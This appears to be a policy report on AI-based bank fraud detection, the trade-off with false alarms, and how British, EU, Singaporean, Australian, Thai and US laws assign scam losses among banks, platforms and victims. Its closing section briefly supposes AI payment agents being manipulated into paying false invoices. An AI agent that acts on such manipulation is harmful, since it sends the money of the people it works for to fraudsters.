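A bank's fraud system gives each payment or account a risk score. Engineers train it on past cases that investigators have labelled fraudulent or honest, and it learns which combinations of details tend to go with fraud. A transfer of 40,000 baht may be normal for a customer, but it looks riskier if it goes at night to a new recipient whose account was opened last week. The bank decides what score justifies a warning, a delay or a phone call.

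Each bank sees only some of a money mule's transactions. If ten victims at ten banks each pay the same mule, each sending bank sees one slightly odd payment. Someone with a view of the whole payment system sees ten strangers sending money to a new account, and the money leaving it within minutes.

The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha*, a joint study with the Bank of England, measured how much this wider view adds. The researchers simulated a year of British payments, with 308 million transactions and 1.8 million accounts at eight fictional banks. They planted 2,000 money-laundering schemes of ten types, so that about 1% of accounts were criminal. For a fair comparison, each system was allowed to flag the same number of accounts.

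| Who looks for the criminal accounts | Share found | Share found for unfamiliar schemes |
|---|---|---|
| The payment system alone | 39% | 31% |
| Banks alone | 44% | 33% |
| Banks using the payment system's scores | 49% | 41% |

The payment system did worse than the banks because it had much less information about each customer. Adding its scores to the banks' own helped, mostly with schemes that involved many accounts at different banks. The overall benefit was modest, at five more criminal accounts found out of every hundred, but it was larger for schemes missing from the system's training data. Banks gained nothing by simply trusting the payment system's score over their own, and had to learn from past investigations when to rely on it.

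The version trained on labelled past cases found 39% of the criminal accounts, compared with 6% for a version that looked only for unusual behaviour. Many honest people also behave unusually, for example when they sell a car or receive an inheritance. A country whose banks don't record and share the outcomes of their investigations will therefore get much less from AI.

The criminals in Hertha behaved as experts thought they would, and they didn't change their methods when the system caught them. A British pilot by Pay.UK, which runs the country's retail payment systems, used billions of real past payments. The PIE task force reports that fraud detection improved by an average of 40%, with five false alarms for each fraud. One supplier's system found 54% of the scams that the banks had missed. This is stronger evidence than Hertha because the data are real, but tests on old payments also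 leave out the criminals' response. The task force adds that some early users of a similar European service reduced their fraud losses by up to 35% in six months, though that figure describes the best results rather than the typical one.

### Why false alarms limit detection

In the earlier example of data sharing, frauds were so rare that even a fairly accurate system stopped about 11 honest payments for each fraud it caught. A less accurate system stops many more. Suppose there are again 100 frauds in a million payments, but the system catches only 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of honest payments. It stops 80 frauds and about 5,000 honest payments, or about 62 honest payments for each fraud.

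In general, the number of honest payments stopped for each fraud is

f(1 − b) / (d × b)

where b is the share of payments that are fraudulent, d is the share of frauds the system catches and f is the share of honest payments it wrongly flags. Because b is tiny, the result depends heavily on f.

| Version of the system | Frauds caught | Honest payments stopped | Honest payments per fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
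| Original | 80 | 5,000 | 62 |
| Catches every fraud | 100 | 5,000 | 50 |
| Wrongly flags 0.04% instead of 0.5% | 80 | 400 | 5 |
| Checks only payments to new recipients | 72 | 250 | 3.5 |

Catching every fraud barely improves the ratio. To match the five false alarms per fraud in the British pilot, the system has to flag honest customers about one-twelfth as often. The last row assumes that 5% of payments go to new recipients and that 90 of the 100 frauds are among them. The system in that row is no more accurate than the original, but it checks only payments to new recipients, where fraud is more common, so it misses a few more frauds and flags far fewer honest customers. This is the case for delaying only risky payments, such as a large first transfer to a stranger.

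Banks can also choose how many accounts to flag. In Hertha, when the payment system flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, 5% of them were honest. When it flagged enough to find 51% of the criminal accounts, 73% of those flagged were honest. The right number depends on what the bank does with flagged accounts. Showing a warning to 62 honest customers for each fraud stopped does little harm, but freezing 62 honest accounts for a week would repeat Thailand's experience of September 2025.

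Customers who see too many warnings learn to tap through them. Someone who has seen twenty false warnings this year will probably ignore a correct one.

### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

Attackers have the advantage in persuasion. Language models have made convincing messages easy to produce, and criminals can adopt a new tool without approval from a regulator or a privacy lawyer. They also have plenty of personal data to work with. Thai PBS World reported that a dataset of 67.1 million Thai health-entitlement records, with names, addresses and national ID numbers, had turned up in groups that trade personal data. A scammer could use a model to write each person a plausible message from these records that appears to come from their own health office.

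Criminals are also harder to detect when they use new methods. Hertha's banks found 52% of the criminal accounts in familiar schemes but only 33% in unfamiliar ones, and AI may help gangs change their methods more often. But better AI helped the defenders most on unfamiliar schemes. A more advanced model improved the payment system's score on them by 130%, although from a low level.

Defenders have the advantage once money moves. A bank can judge a payment by its destination and timing, however well a chatbot wrote the message that led to it. Banks also hold years of records of payments labelled as fraudulent or legitimate, which criminals can't see. Losses fell in Thailand, Australia and Singapore while chatbots were spreading, but freezes, website removals and raids probably caused much of the decline, so it is weak evidence that AI detection works.

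AI should help criminals a great deal if persuading victims is the hardest part of fraud, but less if the hardest part is finding accounts that can receive money and pass it on. In the second case, countries can hold losses down by continuing to close these mule accounts. Thailand's figures fit this case better, at least up to mid-2026. That could change if AI-made identities let gangs open new accounts as easily as they now write messages.

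## Who should bear the loss: victims, banks or digital platforms?

Even good defences let some frauds through, and the victim or a bank now usually bears the loss. In Bangkok, Bailey compared social media companies with newspapers, which implies that the companies should bear more of it.

The comparison with newspapers works better for advertisements than for posts. A newspaper editor chooses every article, while a platform carries billions of posts and private messages that no employee has read. But a platform takes payment for an advertisement, can check it before it appears and decides who sees it. Even so, newspapers don't normally refund readers who lose money to an advertiser, and British consumer law has long protected publishers who had no reason to suspect that an advertisement was unlawful.

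Platforms in Britain also face more liability than Bailey's "no real liability" suggests. Under the Online Safety Act of 2023, the communications regulator, Ofcom, can fine them up to 10% of worldwide revenue if they fail to deal with illegal content, including fraud. But they don't have to repay victims, which is what most of the dispute is about.

### Charging whoever can prevent the fraud

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party will then take precautions that cost less than the harm, without a regulator having to work out which are best.

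In an invented example, a platform has 100 new advertisers, and 15 of them are fraudsters, but the platform doesn't know which. Each advertiser pays the platform $10,000, and each fraudster takes $100,000 from users. The platform can find all 15 by checking identities and licences, at $500 per advertiser.

| The platform's choice | Its earnings if it bears no losses | Its earnings if it bears all losses |
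|---|---|---|
| Run all the advertisements | $1,000,000 | –$500,000 |
| Check everyone and reject the 15 | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Reject everyone | $0 | $0 |

Without liability, the checks would cost the platform $200,000 in fees and lost advertising, although they would save its users $1.5 million. A company might still run them out of decency or concern for its reputation, but they would reduce its profit. With full liability, running the checks becomes the most profitable choice.

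Losses from real scams are harder to assign because the platform, the victim's bank and the receiving bank could each stop the same scam. If the victim's bank pays for the whole loss, the platform and the receiving bank have little reason to help. *Authorised Payment Fraud* (Jones, Kraft and Subramaniam, 2026), a guide for governments, recommends working out who holds the relevant data and can act at each stage of a scam.

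### Meta's income from scam advertisements

The best evidence that platforms face this conflict of interest comes from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents in which the company projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertising for scams and banned goods. According to one document, users saw an estimated 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day.

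Reuters also reported that Meta banned advertisers only when its software estimated at least a 95% chance that they were committing fraud. Meta charged other suspicious advertisers higher prices to deter them. An advertiser with a 90% chance of being a fraudster could therefore stay on the platform and pay Meta more per advertisement than an honest one. The documents also described a limit on how much revenue the team that vetted advertisers could give up.

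Meta replied that the documents gave a selective and distorted picture. It called the 10% estimate rough and overly inclusive because it counted many legitimate advertisements, and said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The $16 billion isn't income from fraud alone, since it also covers things like illegal casinos. But Meta can't easily explain away the 95% threshold as a counting error. The fall in user reports is encouraging but only indirect evidence, as people may stop reporting advertisements if they think nothing will happen.

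Ruth Ray of the trade association UK Finance accuses platforms of "knowingly profiting from fraud" (Computer Weekly, *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud*). On 3 December 2026, the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements (PYMNTS, *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections*, 2026).

### How many scams begin on platforms?

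Banks often say that two-thirds of scams begin online. UK Finance (2026) used this figure, 66% of authorised fraud cases in 2025, to argue that technology companies should contribute financially. However, those cases accounted for only about a third of the money lost.

| Authorised fraud in Britain | Cases that began online | Losses that began online | Losses that began by phone or text |
|---|---|---|---|
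| 2023 | 76% | – | 43% |
| 2024 | about 70% | – | – |
| 2025 | 66% | 32% | 28% |
| First half of 2026 | 58% | 33% | 33% |

All these numbers come from UK Finance. The consumer group Which? reported the earlier ones in *Fraudsters stole £1.17bn from victims in 2023* and *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running*. PYMNTS's *UK APP Fraud Jumps 19% as Scammers Abuse Online Platforms* breaks down the losses for 2025, and Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) gives the latest figures.

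The two shares differ because many online scams are small. Purchase scams, in which a buyer pays for goods that never arrive, made up about 69% of cases in the first half of 2026 but only £66 million of the £316 million lost. Phone scams are rarer, but their victims lose more.

UK Finance's members would pay less if platforms paid more, so they have an interest in how people read these figures. Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) published similar shares in 2024, with 69% of cases and 30% of losses beginning on platforms. Both sets of figures probably depend heavily on what victims remember and tell their banks. The figures support making platforms pay something, but not two-thirds of the bill.

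### Who pays under six different laws

| Place | Who pays the victim | When | How much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Sending and receiving banks, half each | The customer made a domestic transfer and was not grossly careless | Up to £85,000, minus up to £100 |
| European Union, from about late 2028 | The victim's bank, which can recover the money from a platform that ignored a warning | The fraudster posed as the bank | The full amount |
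| Singapore | The bank or, if it did nothing wrong, the telephone company | The firm broke a listed duty in a phishing case | The full loss |
| Australia | Any bank, telephone company or platform at fault | The firm broke its legal duties | Its share of the blame |
| Thailand | Any bank, telephone company or platform at fault | The firm cannot show that it met its regulator's standards | No fixed limit or split |
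| United States | Usually nobody, for authorised fraud | – | – |

Of these laws, only Britain's makes refunds the normal outcome for authorised fraud. Seers, a Reuters journalist, wrote in June 2026 that no other country had such a rule. Under the rule, which took effect in October 2024, the sending bank normally has five business days to pay, and platforms pay nothing. The rule excludes payments abroad, payments to crypto exchanges and most transfers between a customer's own accounts, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned.

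The European Union's refund is narrower, but platforms may have to contribute. A customer who believed she was dealing with her bank gets a full refund if she tells the bank and the police, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. A platform that had been told about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it must reimburse the bank. Finextra reported that large platforms and search engines may carry financial advertisements only from firms authorised in the country concerned. Ecovis' *RegRally Insights* (2026) adds that banks will have to refund losses from other scams if they neglected fraud prevention.

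The rules are not yet in force. Berryman (2026) reported in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that national governments adopted them on 29 October by 27 votes to none. *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026) reports that a European Parliament committee approved them on 1 December and that the final vote is due on 14 December. Ecovis expects the rules to apply about 21 months after publication.

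Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which began in December 2024, assigns losses in sequence. If the bank failed in one of its duties, such as sending an alert about a payment, it bears the whole loss. If the bank met its duties but the telephone company let through a fake text message that it should have blocked, the telephone company pays. If both met their duties, the victim pays. The framework covers only phishing that leads to unauthorised payments, and it leaves out platforms.

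Australia passed its Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. It requires firms to prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams, with fines that can exceed A$50 million, and lets victims seek compensation from several firms through one complaints body. The duties apply only to sectors the government designates, and much of the detail depends on separate codes for each sector. Thailand's decree of April 2025 covers the same three industries but puts the burden of proof on the firms, which makes it the fault-based law most favourable to victims, at least on paper.

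American law protects platforms more than banks or victims. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating platforms as the publisher of what their users post, and it generally covers advertisements too. But in 2024 a federal judge allowed the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest to continue a case against Meta over scam advertisements that used his image, partly because Meta's own advertising tools might have helped shape them. Congress has paid more attention to banks. *Banks Gain New Fraud Tools as House Panel Advances Payments Bills* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that a House committee backed bills in June 2026 to give banks more flexibility in fighting payment fraud.

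The Bangkok shop owner who sent 200,000 baht to a fake investment club would be treated very differently under these laws. In Britain she would probably get all her money back, unless she had paid through a crypto exchange. Singapore's framework wouldn't cover her, because she made the payment herself, and neither would the European rule on fake bank staff. In Australia and Thailand, her refund would depend on whether her bank, the receiving bank or the platform had failed in its duties.

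### What happened when British banks had to pay

Britain offers the best test of whether liability changes what firms do. Before October 2024, many large banks followed a voluntary code on refunds. Its members repaid 68% of their customers' losses in 2023, while most firms outside it repaid 17%. Banks that received stolen money generally paid nothing, whether or not they had signed the code.

Frontier Economics estimated that losses to authorised fraud through Britain's main instant payment system were about 21% lower in the first year of compulsory refunds than in 2023, a saving of £73 million a year. Firms refunded 65% of losses, up from 54%, but total refunds stayed about the same because losses were smaller.

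The evaluation's strongest evidence comes from comparing firms. The five that received the most stolen money relative to their size cut their rates by between 52% and 94%, while the five that received the least cut theirs by at most 23%. This fits the theory, because the new rule cost the first group most. But the comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat, because a firm with an unusually bad record in one period often has a better one in the next, regardless of the law. Every firm also came under the rule at the same time, so the evaluators had no unaffected group to compare them with.

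UK Finance's data look much worse, with losses to authorised fraud rising by 19% in 2025 and by another 22% in the first half of 2026, compared with a year earlier. Frontier Economics attributes the 2025 rise to timing. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, and victims of investment scams can take 18 months to report them, so many claims in its 2025 figures concern scams from before the rule.

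That explanation is reasonable for 2025 but weakens with time. Cases rose 25% in the first half of 2026, and most were purchase scams, which buyers usually notice within weeks. The early gains may have faded, or criminals may have moved to smaller frauds that are harder to detect.

Criminals may also have moved to payments outside the rule. Losses on authorised payments abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, which matters a good deal for the overall balance:

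| Effect of the British rules | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Measured fall in fraud | +73 |
| Likely fall in scams that victims had not yet reported | +18 |
| Firms' extra costs for prevention and administration | –44 to –56 |
| Rise in fraud on payments abroad, if the rules caused all of it | –39 |
| Total | –4 to +8 |

On these assumptions, the rules roughly break even. Frontier Economics thinks the true balance is better because, without the rules, AI and the growth of online payments would probably have increased fraud. That is plausible, but Frontier does not estimate the size of that increase.

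A critic quoted by Payment Expert (2026) asked whether the rules were stopping fraud or "merely reallocating the losses". The rules seem to have done both. Moving a loss from a pensioner to two banks doesn't reduce what criminals earn, but it can still be worthwhile because the banks can absorb the loss more easily.

### Careless customers and staged claims

If banks refund everyone, customers may take less care. The PSR (2026) sees no sign of this so far. Firms rejected about 3% of claims for lack of care in the first 18 months, and 2% in early 2026.

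The rejection rate is a poor measure of caution, though, because firms told Frontier Economics that they found the exception hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless. A better reason to doubt that customers have changed is that most don't know about the refunds. Only 24% of people in a January 2025 survey had heard of the rule, and only half of victims asked for their money back. Customers may become less careful as the rule becomes better known. But few would risk their savings because they might get them back after a week of phone calls, particularly if refunds are capped at £85,000.

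A customer could also invent a scam by sending money to a friend and then claiming a refund. Confirmed cases account for 0.5% of claims by value. A few firms suspect there are more but can't prove it.

The European Union's highest court recently dealt with both problems in a case about unauthorised fraud. A Polish woman lost about €700 after typing her banking details into a fake website, and her bank refused a refund because it thought she had been grossly negligent. On 15 October 2026, the day after the Bangkok launch, the court held that the bank had to pay first. It can recover the money later if it proves gross negligence, according to the Court of Justice's *Payment services* (2026). The bank can withhold the refund only if it reasonably suspects that the customer committed the fraud, and it must report that suspicion to the authorities. This is fair to victims, who are less able than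 the bank to go without the money during the dispute.

Refunds for British victims still depend too much on which bank they use. Refund rates range from 21% to 94% of losses, although differences in record-keeping explain part of the gap. One firm rejected more than a quarter of claims because it said the victim had not taken enough care, while others rejected none for that reason.

### The cost to small payment firms

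A large bank can spread refunds over millions of customers, but a young payment company may not be able to. For most firms in the British evaluation, refund costs either fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue. Three had larger increases, one of them 2.6% of revenue. Frontier Economics found no clear evidence that the rules had driven firms out of the market or kept new ones from entering, though one year is a short time to see such effects.

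Some of this cost is deliberate. A company that opens accounts for almost anyone will receive more stolen money, and paying half of each refund gives it a reason to check its customers. But a single large claim could cost even a careful small firm £42,500. A lower limit for small firms would protect them but also make them more attractive to criminals looking for mule accounts.

### Removing too much, and proving where a scam began

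Liability can also make a platform too cautious. In the advertising example, if each check cost more than $8,500, a platform that bore all the losses would do better to reject all 100 advertisers. It would lose $850,000 in revenue from the 85 honest ones, and if each of them would have made a $10,000 profit from its advertisements, they would lose another $850,000 in total. Rejecting everyone would therefore cost $1.7 million to prevent $1.5 million of fraud. Small and new businesses would probably suffer most, because software is most likely to misclassify them as fraudsters.

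The problem is more serious for ordinary posts, because a platform earns little from any one of them and loses almost nothing by deleting a suspicious one. A post warning people about a scam may contain the same words and pictures as the scam.

The European rule reduces this risk by making platforms liable only for content they had been told about. But a warning often comes after the first victims have paid, and criminals can replace a deleted advertisement within minutes. A platform could act on every warning and still carry the same fraud for months. A separate requirement, that platforms check whether financial advertisers are authorised, deals with this better. It targets the most expensive scams and affects few honest advertisers, because most of them don't sell financial services.

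It is often hard to say where a scam began. The shop owner might see an advertisement on Facebook, look up the club on Google, join a group on Telegram and finally pay after a phone call. Each company could blame the others, and she may have deleted the messages. A law based on fault doesn't require naming a single starting point, but somebody still has to show which failures contributed to the loss. This could take months, even for a claim of a few hundred dollars.

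Platforms could instead pay a levy into a common fund, in proportion to the share of fraud that starts with them. Nobody would have to trace each scam, but the amount platforms owed would depend heavily on how that share was measured. British firms returned £205.7 million to victims of authorised fraud in the first half of 2026. Platforms would owe about £119 million of that by share of cases, but only £68 million by share of losses. Losses are the fairer measure, because the fund would repay lost money. Each platform's share would also need regular updating, or a company that cleaned up its advertisements would keep paying for companies that hadn't.

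Britain may soon have better data on the role of platforms in fraud. The PSR (2026) plans to publish a report on the platforms that fraudsters used most in 2024 and 2025, and to consult in December 2026 on collecting such data every year. It expects to decide on changes to its rules in May 2027. But it regulates payments, so only the government and Parliament could make platforms pay.

### Does a convincing deepfake excuse the victim?

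Under the British rules, customers must pay attention to their bank's warnings, report the fraud promptly, answer the bank's questions and agree to involve the police. None of these duties requires them to recognise a fake, so a mother who sends money after hearing her son's cloned voice is not careless just because she believed it. This seems right, as most listeners in the voice experiments couldn't tell a clone from the real speaker.

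She might still be careless if her bank had warned her about this exact trick and asked her to ring her son first. As deepfakes become more familiar, banks will probably argue that any sensible person would have rung him. But someone who believes her child is in danger doesn't think as calmly as someone reading a warning, so courts should be slow to accept that argument.

Companies have a weaker case for refunds. The British refund rules cover individuals, very small businesses and charities, so a firm as large as Arup would get nothing back after being deceived by a fake video meeting. A large company can require a second person to confirm every big transfer for much less than its bank would spend trying to judge whether a video call was real.

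### Should AI developers pay?

None of the six laws makes AI developers bear any of the loss. Developers are rarely the party that can prevent fraud at the lowest cost, because scammers' friendly messages look like anyone else's and developers can't see what criminals do with freely available models. A law that made developers pay for every scam involving their models would mainly penalize those that keep good enough records for an investigator to trace the messages.

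The case is stronger for companies that sell voice cloning. They can ask for proof that the speaker agreed, such as a recording of the speaker reading a random sentence, and this costs very little compared with the harm a stolen voice can do. Companies that host chatbots could similarly look for single accounts that run hundreds of similar romances at once. Courts could apply a duty to take specific precautions like these more easily than general liability, because they could check whether a company had taken them without anyone having to prove which model wrote which message.

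Platforms' own AI tools could weaken their legal protection. If a fraudster uploads a finished advertisement, the platform can say it only carried someone else's content. That defence is much less convincing, even under Section 230, when the platform's software writes the text, makes the picture and picks the people most likely to respond.

Developers would bear the most responsibility for fraud when AI agents make payments. When an agent pays a false invoice, the bank sees only a valid instruction, so the developer is best placed to make the agent check invoices and resist manipulation. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, plans a framework covering agents' identity, the authority people delegate to them and who is accountable for what they do, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). Settling who pays would be easier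 before millions of people use such agents than after the first large fraud.
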